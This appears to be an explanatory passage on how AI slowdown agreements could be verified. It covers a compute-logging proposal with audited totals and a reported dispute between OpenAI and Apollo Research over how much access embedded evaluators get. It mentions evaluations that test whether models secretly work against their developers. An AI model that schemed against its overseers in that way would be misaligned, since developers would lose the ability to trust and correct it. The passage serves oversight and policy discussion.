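Any agreement also needs verification. An evaluator with access to a model can measure its loss or test score fairly easily. The evaluator must also establish that the company has no stronger model elsewhere, which requires an account of how the company uses its chips.

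In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing jobs, with details such as the user, model, data and chip-hours, and sort them into capabilities research and other work. Auditors would check the logs, and the company would publish the totals. In one example, a slowdown reduces the share of compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that basic logging would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to cheat, but they argue that further safeguards could keep the error to about 6%.

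Evaluators would also need wide access inside the company, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how hard this is to settle. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to send six people for four months to check whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

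By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had said publicly that OpenAI had not given the promised access and had narrowed the evaluation to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, called this a misrepresentation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Chen said the evaluators could study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, with its transcripts and monitors, and could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. But evaluators who can see only one training run can't rule out that another run has produced a model above an agreed ceiling.
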